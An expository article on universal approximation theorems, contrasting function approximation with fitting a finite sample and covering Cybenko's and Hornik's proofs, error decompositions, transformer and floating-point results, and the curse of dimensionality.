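# Universal approximation theorems and fitting a finite sample

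## How does approximating a function differ from fitting a sample?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the network's outputs come close to a set of known examples, and people use the network on inputs outside that set. Universal approximation theorems instead concern which functions a network can come close to at all. In the best-known versions, Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, and Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved that for every continuous function on a closed, bounded region and every tolerance, some network stays within that tolerance of the function everywhere on the region.

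Training a network differs from approximating a function because the person training it usually knows the function's values at only finitely many inputs, chooses the network's size beforehand, and relies on an algorithm that may not find the best weights.

The theorems do not specify how large the network must be, and for some functions it must be astronomically large. A network of moderate size can pass exactly through any finite set of points with distinct inputs, but at a given size there may be no best choice of weights, and the training algorithm may fail to find good weights even when they exist. A perfect fit to the examples does not by itself limit the error at other inputs. Limiting that error requires further assumptions, for instance about the smoothness of the function, the size of the weights, or which of the many perfect fits the algorithm picks.

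### A network, a target and five points

Take a single input $x$ between 0 and 1. A network with one hidden layer computes

$$N(x) = c + \sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j\,\sigma(w_j x + b_j).$$

Each term of the sum comes from one hidden unit, which multiplies the input by $w_j$, adds $b_j$ and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$, the activation function. The output layer multiplies each unit's result by $v_j$, adds these up and adds a constant $c$. The number of units, $m$, is the width. Here "weights" means all $3m+1$ adjustable numbers, though many authors use the word only for the multipliers and call $b_j$ and $c$ biases. Cybenko worked with sigmoidal activation functions, which tend to 0 far to the left and to 1 far to the right. A common choice today is the ReLU, $\max(0, t)$, which is zero for negative $t$ and leaves positive $t$ unchanged.

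The target function is the one the network should reproduce. Here it is one full sine wave, $f(x) = \sin(2\pi x)$ on $[0,1]$. The sample, meaning the input-output pairs available for training, has five points:

| $x$ | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Three ReLU units reproduce all five values:

$$Z(x) = 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac14) + 8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac34).$$

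This function rises with slope 4 until $x = 1/4$, where the unit with multiplier −8 switches on and changes the slope to −4. At $x = 3/4$ the last unit changes it back to 4. The graph zigzags through the five points. A network interpolates a sample if it fits every point exactly, as $Z$ does.

### Three ways to count the error

The training error is the mean squared error on the sample,

$$\hat R(N) = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(y_i - N(x_i)\bigr)^2,$$

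which textbooks also call the empirical risk. For the zigzag it is zero.

The uniform error is the largest gap between the network and the target on the region, $\max_x |f(x) - N(x)|$. Between 0 and 1/4 the zigzag is a straight line below the sine curve, and the gap is largest near $x = 0.14$, where it is about 0.21.

The population error, or risk, is the expected squared error on a fresh input-output pair, $R(N) = \mathbb{E}[(Y - N(X))^2]$. It depends on which inputs turn up and how often, so it needs a probability distribution. If $X$ is equally likely to fall anywhere in $[0,1]$ and $Y = f(X)$, the zigzag's population error is the integral of the squared gap, $5/6 - 8/\pi^2 \approx 0.023$. (The five inputs above are an even grid, for easy arithmetic. Statistical guarantees normally assume that the sample consists of independent random draws from the same distribution as future inputs.)

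The appropriate measure of distance depends on the application. In *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, Hornik (1991) used the uniform distance for applications where the network must do well on all inputs at once, and averages such as the mean square for applications with random inputs.

The uniform error is the most demanding of these measures. If it is at most $\varepsilon$ and the outputs are exact values of $f$, then no squared error exceeds $\varepsilon^2$, so the training error and the population error are both at most $\varepsilon^2$. A small training or population error gives no such bound on the uniform error. The function $\sin(2\pi x) + 10\sin(4\pi x)$ agrees with the target at all five sample inputs but is off by 10 at $x = 1/8$. It is continuous, so by the universal approximation theorems, networks can approximate it as closely as they can approximate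 the target.

A lower training error does not guarantee a lower population error. Multiplying the zigzag by $12/\pi^2 \approx 1.216$, which only requires larger output weights, makes it overshoot the sine at 1/4 and 3/4 and raises its training error from 0 to 0.019. But its population error falls from 0.023 to 0.007, because it is now closer to the sine over most of the interval. The uniform error barely changes, from 0.21 to 0.22.

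### Infimum, minimum and dense

The infimum of a set of numbers is its greatest lower bound. The set 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on has infimum 0, because every member is greater than 0 and no number greater than 0 is below them all. The set has no minimum, because no member equals 0. When a member equals the infimum, that member attains it, and the infimum is also the minimum.

If the infimum of the error is zero, then for every positive tolerance some network has an error below it, but there may be no network with an error of exactly zero. No ReLU network of finite width has zero error on the sine, because such a network is made of straight pieces and no part of a sine wave is straight.

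A class of functions is dense, for a given way of measuring distance, if for every target and every tolerance it contains a function within that tolerance of the target. The fractions are dense in the real numbers in the same sense, since there are fractions as close to $\sqrt2$ as one likes, though none equals it. So a class of networks is dense in the continuous functions exactly when, for every continuous target, the infimum of the distances from its networks to the target is zero.

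### The two problems side by side

Lim, Michałek and Qi (2019), in *Best k-layer neural network approximations*, set the two problems next to each other. In the notation above, the approximation problem for a one-hidden-layer network is to find

$$\inf_{m}\ \inf_{\theta \in \mathbb{R}^{3m+1}}\ \max_{x \in [0,1]} \bigl| f(x) - N_{m,\theta}(x) \bigr|,$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. The training problem is to find

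$$\inf_{\theta \in \mathbb{R}^{3m+1}}\ \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl( y_i - N_{m,\theta}(x_i) \bigr)^2 \qquad \text{with } m \text{ fixed}.$$

Lim and colleagues use the sum of squares instead of the mean, which does not change which weights do best.

| | Approximation problem | Training problem |
|---|---|---|
| What is known | all of $f$ | $n$ input-output pairs |
| What is held fixed | the target and the tolerance | the activation function and the width |
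| What may vary | the width and the weights | the weights only |
| Where error counts | everywhere on the region | at the $n$ sample inputs |
| Noise in the outputs | none | possible |

In the approximation problem, the infimum for the sine is zero only because the outer infimum ranges over all widths $m$. A ReLU network of width $m$ has at most $m$ kinks, so it is a straight line on some interval in $[0,1]$ of length at least $1/(m+1)$, and no straight line matches a sine wave on such an interval. The infimum of the error at each fixed width is therefore positive, and it approaches zero as the width grows. Cybenko's theorem accordingly puts no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights, and he describes the paper in his summary as having "focused only on existence".

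In the training problem the width is fixed, and the infimum can be well above zero. With a single ReLU unit, the network's output either never falls or never rises as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. If it never rises, it misses the sample's rises from 0 to 1 at the start and from −1 to 0 at the end. Each miss adds at least 1/2 to the sum of squared errors, so the training error is at least 1/5. If the output never falls, it misses the drop from 1 to −1 in the middle, which adds at least 2 to the sum, so the training error is at least 2/5. Three units bring it to zero, as the zigzag shows. Lim and colleagues prove that for some other widths and samples, no choice of weights attains the infimum.

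The two problems also differ in what is known about $f$. Lim and colleagues call the approximation problem infinite-dimensional and the training problem finite-dimensional. In the running example, each setting of the weights produces five numbers, the network's outputs at the five inputs, and training looks for the setting whose outputs are closest to (0, 1, 0, −1, 0). Training uses no other information about $f$, so two targets that agree at the five inputs give the same training problem, however much they differ in between. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (2025) uses "theory-to-practice gap" to mean the resulting gap between an approximation that exists in theory and one that can be computed from the available information.

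In the approximation problem, $f$ has one value at each input, but real data are also often noisy, so the same input can have different outputs. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, give the example of a database of coffees with quality ratings, where a colleague may taste a brand already on the list and rate it differently. The usual model is $Y = f(X) + \xi$, where $\xi$ is a random error that averages zero. No predictor's population error can then be lower than the variance of $\xi$, which is called the noise level. Lim and colleagues assume that the outputs are exact values of $f$, as they are in the running example.

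### Approximation, estimation and optimisation error

People train a network in order to use it on new inputs, so the quantity that finally matters is the population error. In 2007 Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split its excess over the best possible predictor into three parts. Write $g^*$ for the network of the chosen width with the lowest population error, $\hat g$ for the one with the lowest training error, and $\tilde g$ for the one the algorithm actually returns. Then

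$$R(\tilde g) - R(f) = \underbrace{R(g^*) - R(f)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{R(\hat g) - R(g^*)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{R(\tilde g) - R(\hat g)}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation holds whichever networks fill those roles. Approximation error comes from the limits of the chosen class, estimation error from choosing a network using a finite sample instead of the full distribution, and optimisation error from an algorithm that does not find the best weights for the sample. Bottou and Bousquet average each part over random samples.

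Suppose training a width-3 network on the five points returns the zigzag, which has an excess error of 0.023. The stretched zigzag is also a width-3 network and has a population error of 0.007, so the approximation error is at most 0.007. The optimisation error is zero because the zigzag has zero training error, the lowest possible. The rest, at least two thirds of the total, is estimation error, which arises because five points are too few to distinguish the stretched zigzag as the better fit to the population.

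The optimisation term can be negative. Had the algorithm halted early at the stretched zigzag, it would have fitted the sample worse and predicted better. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, measure optimisation error on the sample instead, as the training error of $\tilde g$ minus the infimum, which is never negative. The price is an inequality in place of an equation. Let $S$ be the largest gap between training error and population error over all networks in the class. For any network $g$ in the class,

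$$R(\tilde g) \le \hat R(\tilde g) + S \le \hat R(g) + \mathcal{E}_{\text{opt}} + S \le R(g) + \mathcal{E}_{\text{opt}} + 2S,$$

and taking $g$ as good as the class allows bounds the excess by the approximation error plus $2S$ plus the optimisation error. The bound is useful only if $S$ is finite, which requires some limit on the networks. Three ReLU units can form a spike of any height between $x = 1/4$ and $x = 1/2$ that is zero at all five sample inputs. Its training error is 0.4 whatever its height, while its population error has no ceiling.

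Universal approximation theorems concern only the approximation error, and only how it behaves as the width grows. A network within $\varepsilon$ of the target everywhere has an excess population error of at most $\varepsilon^2$, so the approximation error is at most $\varepsilon^2$ at some width. The theorems do not identify that width, which is why Jiao and colleagues call them qualitative. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats approximation as one of three requirements of learning. The other two are that the algorithm finds competitive weights and that the resulting function does well on unseen data. Extra width also enlarges the function class, which in Bottou and Bousquet's account lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error. Very wide networks often depart from this classical pattern.

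Hornik and colleagues concluded from their theorem in 1989 that any failure in applications must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a deterministic relation between input and output. Too few hidden units cause approximation error, and the lack of a deterministic relation is noise. "Inadequate learning" then covers both a poor algorithm and a sample that is too small, which need different remedies. A better algorithm cannot help someone who has only the five points above, because $\sin(2\pi x)$ and $\sin(2\pi x) + 10\sin(4\pi x)$ fit them equally well.

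## What do the theorems of Cybenko and Hornik prove?

Cybenko's theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer and $d$ inputs, each between 0 and 1, so the region is the unit cube $[0,1]^d$. Take any continuous sigmoidal activation function $\sigma$. Then for every continuous function $f$ on the cube and every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, there exist a width $m$ and weights $v_j, w_j, b_j$ such that

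$$\Bigl|\, f(x) - \sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x + b_j) \Bigr| < \varepsilon \quad\text{for every } x \in [0,1]^d.$$

Here $w_j$ is a list of $d$ multipliers, one for each input, and $w_j \cdot x$ is the sum of each input times its multiplier. The formula has no output constant $c$, but a unit with $w_j = 0$ can supply one.

In the statement, the width and the weights come after $f$ and $\varepsilon$, so they may depend on both. The input $x$ comes last, so the same network must work for every $x$ in the cube. Moving "there exists a width" ahead of "for every tolerance" would make the statement false for ReLU networks, since every fixed width leaves a positive error on the sine wave. The region also has to be bounded. A sigmoidal network with one input approaches a constant in each direction, so its uniform error against a sine wave on the whole line is at least 1.

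Cybenko also treated classification, where the target jumps from one label to another, so no continuous network can match it exactly. He proved that for any split of the cube into finitely many measurable regions, some network comes within $\varepsilon$ of the correct label except on a set of volume at most $\varepsilon$. For a single closed region, he also proved that some network misclassifies only points outside the region that are less than $\varepsilon$ from it.

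### Cybenko's proof

The proof is by contradiction, and the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) still presents it in much the same form. The set $S$ of networks of every width is a linear subspace of the continuous functions on the cube, because adding two networks gives a network whose width is the sum of theirs, and multiplying a network by a number changes only its output weights. Networks of one fixed width generally do not form a subspace, because the sum of two of them may need twice the width.

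Suppose that $S$ is not dense. Then by the Hahn–Banach theorem, a basic result of functional analysis, there is a bounded linear functional $L$ that is zero on every network but not on every continuous function. A linear functional assigns a number to each function and respects sums and multiples. Bounded means that $L$ assigns small numbers to functions whose values are small everywhere. Similarly, height above a plane through the origin in three-dimensional space is a linear functional that is zero only on the plane.

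The identity activation, $\sigma(t) = t$, shows what such a functional looks like when density does fail. With one input, every identity network is a straight line, and

$$L(h) = h(0) - 2h(\tfrac12) + h(1)$$

is zero for every straight line. For $h(x) = x^2$ it equals 1/2. Since $L(h)$ is never more than four times the largest absolute value of $h$, no straight line stays within less than 1/8 of $x^2$ on the whole interval.

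The next step turns $L$ into an integral. By the Riesz representation theorem there is a finite signed measure $\mu$, a distribution of positive and negative mass over the cube, with $L(h) = \int h\,d\mu$ for every continuous $h$. (In the straight-line example the mass is 1 at 0, −2 at 1/2 and 1 at 1.) A single hidden unit is itself a network, so

$$\int \sigma(w\cdot x + b)\,d\mu(x) = 0 \quad\text{for all } w \text{ and } b.$$

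Cybenko calls $\sigma$ discriminatory if only the zero measure satisfies this equation for all $w$ and $b$. If $\sigma$ is discriminatory, then $\mu$ is zero and so is $L$, which contradicts the choice of $L$. Therefore $S$ is dense.

What remains is to show that sigmoidal functions are discriminatory. Consider the unit $\sigma(\lambda(w\cdot x + b) + \varphi)$ and let $\lambda$ grow. The unit becomes a step. Its value tends to 1 on the half-space $H$ where $w \cdot x + b > 0$ and to 0 on the opposite side, and it stays at $\sigma(\varphi)$ on the boundary plane $P$. Every one of these units has integral zero, and because their values stay bounded, the limit has integral zero too:

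$$\mu(H) + \sigma(\varphi)\,\mu(P) = 0 \quad\text{for every } \varphi.$$

As $\varphi$ goes to minus infinity, $\sigma(\varphi)$ tends to 0, so $\mu(H) = 0$. It follows that $\mu(P) = 0$ as well.

With one input, the proof is almost complete. Half-spaces are half-lines, the difference of two half-lines is an interval, and a measure that gives every interval zero mass is the zero measure. With several inputs, it remains to show that positive and negative mass cannot cancel in every half-space. Cybenko fixes a direction $w$. Every slab between two planes perpendicular to $w$ has zero mass, so $\int h(w\cdot x)\,d\mu = 0$ for every step function $h$. Step functions can approximate sine and cosine arbitrarily closely, so the integral is also zero when $h$ is a sine or cosine. Over all directions and frequencies, these integrals make up the Fourier transform of $\mu$, and only the zero measure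 has a Fourier transform that is zero everywhere.

The argument uses neither a particular target $f$ nor a sample. The proof is by contradiction, starting from the assumption that some function has no network that approximates it well, so it doesn't provide a width, a set of weights or a method for finding them.

Cybenko cites more explicit, constructive proofs of the theorem by Carroll and Dickinson and by Jones, and he had earlier given one himself for networks with two hidden layers. His theorem leaves the width open, but he suspected "quite strongly" that the overwhelming majority of approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". He based this suspicion on the curse of dimensionality, the tendency of approximation problems to become exponentially harder as the number of inputs grows, but gave no proof.

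### Which activation functions work?

Hornik and colleagues proved the theorem independently and by a different route, relying mainly on the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which concerns families of continuous functions on a closed, bounded region. Suppose such a family is closed under addition, multiplication and scaling. If it also contains, for any two distinct points, a function that takes different values at them and, for every point, a function that is not zero there, then it is dense in the continuous functions on that region.

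Ordinary networks do not meet these conditions directly, because the product of two sigmoidal units is generally not a sum of sigmoidal units. Hornik and colleagues got round this with cosines. Sums of products of cosines satisfy the conditions, and the identity

$$\cos a\,\cos b = \tfrac12\cos(a+b) + \tfrac12\cos(a-b)$$

turns every product back into a sum. So plain sums of cosines are dense. The last step replaces each cosine by a combination of squashing functions, which are sigmoidal functions that never decrease. To imitate a continuous squashing function, they stack many small, steep copies of the given one, like the steps of a staircase. Suitably shifted and scaled copies of one particular squashing function then add up to a cosine on any bounded interval.

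The staircase also works if the squashing function has jumps, so their theorem covers the threshold unit, which is 0 for negative inputs and 1 otherwise. It also extends from continuous targets to all measurable functions, which include almost every function that arises in applications. A measurable function may jump too often for a small uniform error to be possible, so they bounded the probability of a large error instead. For every measurable target, every probability distribution of the inputs and every $\varepsilon$, some network is off by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability less than $\varepsilon$. The network may depend on the distribution.

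Two years later Hornik removed the condition on the shape of the activation function. He kept Cybenko's Hahn–Banach argument but strengthened its last step, proving that every bounded function that is not constant is discriminatory. If the function is also continuous, networks that use it are dense in the uniform distance. He also proved that networks with smooth bounded activation functions can approximate a target's derivatives along with its values, which matters for uses such as controlling smooth robot movements.

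Hornik concluded that the multilayer architecture, more than the choice of activation function, gives networks "the potential of being universal learning machines". His theorems support the word "universal", but they don't address learning. He did warn that activation functions would not all perform equally well in specific learning problems.

The ReLU is unbounded, so Hornik's theorem does not apply to it directly, but it does apply to the ramp $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(t-1)$, which two ReLU units produce. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) proved in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* that, among activation functions that are piecewise continuous and bounded on every bounded interval, exactly the nonpolynomial ones give dense sets of networks.

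One direction has a short proof. If $\sigma$ is a polynomial of degree $k$, every network with one hidden layer of any width is a polynomial of degree at most $k$, and such polynomials are not dense.

For the other direction, suppose first that $\sigma$ is smooth and there is one input. The difference quotient

$$\frac{\sigma((w+h)x + b) - \sigma(wx+b)}{h}$$

is a network with two units. As $h$ shrinks it tends to $x\,\sigma'(wx+b)$, which at $w = 0$ is a multiple of $x$. Repeating the step $k$ times gives $x^k$ multiplied by the $k$-th derivative of $\sigma$ at $b$. Since $\sigma$ is not a polynomial, for each $k$ some $b$ makes that derivative nonzero. Networks therefore come as close as one likes to every power of $x$, hence to every polynomial, and by Weierstrass's theorem polynomials come as close as one likes to every continuous function on a bounded interval.

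If $\sigma$ is not smooth, Leshno and colleagues average shifted copies of it to get a smooth function that networks can approximate. They prove that some such average is not a polynomial. They then extend the proof from one input to several, using the fact that sums of functions of the form $g(a\cdot x)$ are dense in the continuous functions of several variables.

This proof gives an idea of the weights involved. Take the exponential function as activation and $x^2$ on $[0,1]$ as target. Two units and a constant give

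$$\frac{e^{hx} - 2 + e^{-hx}}{h^2} \approx x^2.$$

With $h = 0.1$ the uniform error is about 0.0008 and the output weights are 100. With $h = 0.01$ the error falls to about 0.000008 and the output weights rise to 10,000. As $h$ shrinks toward zero, the weights grow without limit while the width stays at two.

Leshno and colleagues also showed that the added constant $b_j$ is essential for some activation functions. Without it, networks of sine units can compute only odd functions, so they cannot approximate the cosine on $[-1,1]$. They also remarked that there is a continuous activation function with which a single unit can approximate any continuous function of one variable arbitrarily well on any bounded interval, so we may learn little about a network from its width alone. Such an activation function can exist because some countable list of functions is dense, and the graph of a single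 function on the whole real line can contain a copy of each of them. The weight $w$ and the constant $b$ then select the right stretch of the graph.

With more layers, an even weaker condition on the activation function is enough. One hidden layer of squaring units produces only quadratic functions, but each additional layer doubles the degree. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) characterises universality for a broad class of deep models whose activation functions meet a tameness condition, which rules out, for example, a sine wave on the whole line. Such a model is universal exactly when its available activation functions are not all affine (linear plus a constant).

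### Building a network by hand

In one dimension, a direct construction produces the network. Sutherland (2025), in *Universal Approximation*, a set of course notes, gives it for threshold units and points out that ReLU units can do the same with straight pieces. Let $f$ be a function on $[0,1]$ that changes by at most $M$ per unit of input, so that $|f(x) - f(z)| \le M|x-z|$. Divide the interval into $m$ equal parts with end points $t_j = j/m$, and let

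$$s_j = m\,\bigl(f(t_{j+1}) - f(t_j)\bigr)$$

be the average slope of $f$ on part number $j$, counting from 0. With $s_{-1} = 0$, the network is

$$N(x) = f(0) + \sum_{j=0}^{m-1} (s_j - s_{j-1})\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - t_j).$$

Each unit switches on at one division point and changes the slope there, so the graph joins the points $(t_j, f(t_j))$ by straight lines. For the sine wave with $m = 4$, the slope does not change at 1/2, so the unit at that point has coefficient 0 and the other units form the three-unit zigzag.

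To bound the error, take an $x$ that lies a fraction $\lambda$ of the way from $t_j$ to $t_{j+1}$. There the network's output is the average of $f(t_j)$ and $f(t_{j+1})$ with weights $1-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, and therefore

$$|f(x) - N(x)| \le (1-\lambda)\,M\frac{\lambda}{m} + \lambda\,M\frac{1-\lambda}{m} = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\frac{M}{m} \le \frac{M}{2m}.$$

A width of $M/(2\varepsilon)$, rounded up, is enough. For the sine wave $M$ is $2\pi$, so 315 units guarantee a uniform error of at most 0.01.

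This proof supplies the width and every weight, and it resembles training because it uses the target only through its values at $m+1$ inputs. The guarantee also needs $M$, which those values do not determine. With $m = 4$, the construction returns the same zigzag for $\sin(2\pi x)$ and $\sin(2\pi x) + 10\sin(4\pi x)$. The error bound $M/(2m)$ is about 0.8 for the first function. For the second, $M$ is $42\pi$, the bound is about 16.5, and the actual error exceeds 10.

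### Other dense classes

Many other families of functions are dense in the continuous functions on a bounded region. Polynomials are dense by Weierstrass's theorem, and in 1912 Sergei Bernstein gave an explicit formula for the approximating polynomial that uses only values of $f$ at evenly spaced points. Cybenko wrote that, viewed as approximations, his sums merely generalise finite Fourier series, which are sums of sines and cosines.

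A lookup table can also approximate any continuous function $f$ on the cube. It divides the cube into small boxes and stores the value of $f$ at one point of each. If the boxes are small enough, $f$ changes by less than $\varepsilon$ within each one, so the table is within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ everywhere. Sutherland's network of threshold units is a table of this kind in one dimension. A decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single inputs and returns a stored number, can reproduce any such table. Sutherland remarks that one rarely hears that "decision trees can do anything", though it is just as true of them as of networks.

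Kernel methods predict with sums $\sum_i a_i\,k(x, z_i)$, where the kernel $k$ measures how similar $x$ is to a stored point $z_i$. A kernel is universal if these sums are dense. The exponential kernel $k(x,z) = e^{x\cdot z}$ is universal by Stone–Weierstrass, because the product of $e^{z\cdot x}$ and $e^{z'\cdot x}$ is $e^{(z+z')\cdot x}$, which has the same form. Its sums are also one-hidden-layer networks with an exponential activation function. It follows that the widely used Gaussian kernel, $e^{-|x-z|^2/2}$, is universal too. If a sum of exponentials approximates $f(x)\,e^{|x|^2/2}$, then multiplying it by $e^{-|x|^2/2}$ gives a sum of Gaussians that approximates $f$. The error does not increase, because $e^{-|x|^2/2}$ is never more than 1.

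Density is therefore weak evidence about what makes neural networks useful. Hornik and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from it, that the successes of networks were "not just flukes" but reflected their power of universal approximation. Their three reasons for failure apply equally to polynomials and tables, with the degree or the number of boxes in place of the number of units. Density rules out one explanation of a failure, that no network of any size comes close to the target. It cannot explain why a network predicts well where a polynomial or a table fitted to the same data predicts badly.

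Hornik and colleagues had themselves raised a similar objection to an older result. Kolmogorov proved in 1957 that finite sums and compositions of functions of one variable represent every continuous function of several variables exactly. Advocates of neural networks had cited his theorem in their support, but Hornik and colleagues judged that it "does not and cannot explain the successes achieved in applications", because it requires a different, unknown nonlinear function for each target, whereas practitioners use the same few activation functions for every target. Their own theorem allows the same activation function to be used for every target.

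### Transformers

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, turns one sequence of vectors into another. In its attention layers, each position receives a weighted average of values computed from all the positions. The weights come from the softmax function, which converts a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If one score is much higher than the others, it gets almost all the weight. Most transformers also contain feed-forward layers, which are ordinary one-hidden-layer networks applied to each position separately. Earlier universality proofs relied on the feed-forward layers or on many layers of attention.

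Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention*, proved that two attention layers with linear maps can approximate any continuous sequence-to-sequence function on a closed, bounded region. In place of the ReLU, they use a linear function clipped to stay between two values $a$ and $b$. They divide the range from $a$ to $b$ into $p$ equal steps, store the division points inside the attention layer, and set the scores so that the softmax picks the stored point nearest to the target value. The error is at most $(b-a)/p$ plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the scores are scaled up. The attention layer works as a lookup table, and a smaller error requires a longer table and larger weights. *Attention Mechanism, Max-Affine Partition, and Universal Approximation* (2025) reduces the requirement to one single-head attention layer with linear maps.

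Theorems of this kind usually fix the sequence length in advance. *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths* (2026) instead proves that for every $\varepsilon$ there is one list of parameters that approximates the targets to within $\varepsilon$ at all sequence lengths, provided that the targets for the different lengths extend together to one continuous function on continuous-time inputs. A converse theorem shows that this condition is necessary. The result is stronger than one that allows a separate network for each length, but it still proves only that suitable parameters exist. The paper's learning guarantee is a separate result that depends on the regularity of the target.

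### Floating-point arithmetic

All the theorems so far assume exact real numbers. Computers store numbers in a fixed number of bits and round after every operation. This makes the problem fundamentally different, because the set of possible inputs is finite. The 16-bit floating-point format has 30,721 different numbers between −1 and 1, and the 32-bit format has about 2.1 billion.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, proved that for any target function, continuous or not, some floating-point network returns the correctly rounded value at every representable input in $[-1,1]^d$. The error against the rounded target is zero, so here the infimum is attained. Their theorem covers the ReLU, the sigmoid and most other activation functions in practical use. It also covers the identity, which is not universal in exact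 arithmetic but works here because rounding errors make the network's output nonlinear. Conversely, an activation function that is constant over the whole range of representable numbers and rises only beyond it can be universal in exact arithmetic but is not in floating-point arithmetic.

The proof is constructive, and the authors published the construction as a Python program. It therefore shows more than existence, but it starts from the whole rounded target, which could simply be stored as a table. If a sample covers only some of the inputs, the theorem does not determine the values at the rest.

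*Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more realistic model of arithmetic. In this model, graphics processors may add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounded sum, and software computes functions such as tanh only approximately. Exact representation is still possible with most common activation functions. It requires that, for any two different inputs, some unit in the first layer gives different outputs. The correctly rounded cosine fails this condition in several number formats, although the cosine is universal in exact arithmetic.

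Finite precision limits the sequence lengths that transformers can handle. Yun and colleagues (2020) proved that, in exact arithmetic, transformers without positional information can approximate every function that treats the tokens alike regardless of order, at every sequence length. Park, Park and Hwang (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers*, showed that with $p$ bits after the leading digit, floating-point transformers can represent every such function exactly for sequences of up to $6\cdot 2^p - 2$ tokens, but from $9 \cdot 2^p$ tokens on there are some they cannot represent. These thresholds are 6,142 and 9,216 tokens for the 16-bit format ($p = 10$), and 22 and 36 for an 8-bit format with $p = 2$. The limit arises because repeatedly adding the same number eventually stops changing the sum, as each addition is rounded away, so the attention layer can no longer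 count identical tokens.

None of these extensions uses a sample. Some other theorems do come with a way to find the weights. *Constructive Universal Approximation and Sure Convergence for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) classifies the results of Cybenko and of Hornik and colleagues as nonconstructive and contrasts them with recent work that combines an approximation guarantee with an explicit training procedure. An earlier example is the greedy algorithm that Barron and colleagues analysed in 2008, which adds hidden units one at a time.

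## How large must a network be to approximate a function well?

The theorems of Cybenko and Hornik show that the error for any continuous target can be made arbitrarily small by increasing the width, but they don't bound the error at a given width. For example, suppose ReLU networks with one hidden layer of fixed width $m$ are used to approximate $\sin(2\pi kx)$ on $[0,1]$, where $k$ is a positive integer. Each network is linear on some interval of length at least $1/(m+1)$. If $k \ge 2(m+1)$, the target completes at least two full waves on that interval, so it has a peak, a trough and another peak there. With an error below 1, the network would have to be positive, then negative, then positive again at those points, which is impossible for a linear function. So at every width, the error is at least 1 for some of these targets, which is no better than approximating them by the constant 0,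 even though the smallest achievable error for each fixed $k$ tends to zero as the width grows.

A rate bounds the error for a whole class of functions by a formula in the width, such as an error of at most $C/m$ for every function in the class when the network has width $m$. Anyone who needs an error of at most $\varepsilon$ can then choose the width $C/\varepsilon$ without knowing which function in the class is the target. The network built by hand in the previous section gives such a rate, $M/(2m)$, for functions of one input that change by at most $M$ per unit of input. This rate doesn't cover all the sine targets at once, because their $M$ is $2\pi k$, which has no upper limit. Every rate needs some restriction on the class, as the limit $M$ is here.

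### Grids and the curse of dimensionality

Suppose a target function of $d$ inputs on the cube $[0,1]^d$ changes by at most $h$ when no input changes by more than $h$. Cutting each side of the cube into $1/\varepsilon$ equal parts makes $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ cells, and a table with the target's value at one corner of each cell is within $\varepsilon$ of the target everywhere. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the table has 10 entries with one input, 100 with two and $10^{10}$ with ten. Storing the value at the centre of each cell instead allows cells twice as wide, which reduces the table for ten inputs to $5^{10}$ entries, or about 9.8 million. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that table needs about $10^{17}$ entries.

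The survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) describes a ReLU network with two hidden layers that copies the table using a number of units proportional to the number of cells, if the error is measured as an average over the cube.

Smoother targets need fewer cells. In *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, Yarotsky (2016) considered functions whose derivatives up to order $n$ are at most 1 in size. On each cell he used a Taylor polynomial of degree $n-1$ instead of a single number. Its error on a cell of side $h$ is at most proportional to $h^n$, so about $\varepsilon^{-d/n}$ cells are enough. He built ReLU networks that carry out this scheme with at most $c\,\varepsilon^{-d/n}(\ln(1/\varepsilon)+1)$ weights.

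With $d = n = 10$ the exponent is only 1, but the constant $c$ also depends on $d$ and $n$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Yarotsky's formulas allow up to $2.8\times10^{18}$ separate products, far more than the number of entries in the simple table.

### Can a cleverer network do better?

A count of functions shows how much information any method must store. Take the $5^{10}$ cells of side 0.2 and put a pyramid-shaped bump in each, with height 0.1 or −0.1 at the centre and zero on the cell's boundary. Every choice of signs gives a permitted target, so there are $2^{5^{10}}$ of them. Any two differ by 0.2 at some centre, so no network has an error below 0.1 for both. A fixed architecture with $W$ weights of $B$ bits each can compute at most $2^{WB}$ functions. Therefore, for errors below $\varepsilon$,

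$$WB \ge \Bigl(\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\Bigr)^d.$$

This is about 9.8 million bits for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and about 12 petabytes for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The same count applies to polynomials, tables and any other method with $W$ stored numbers.

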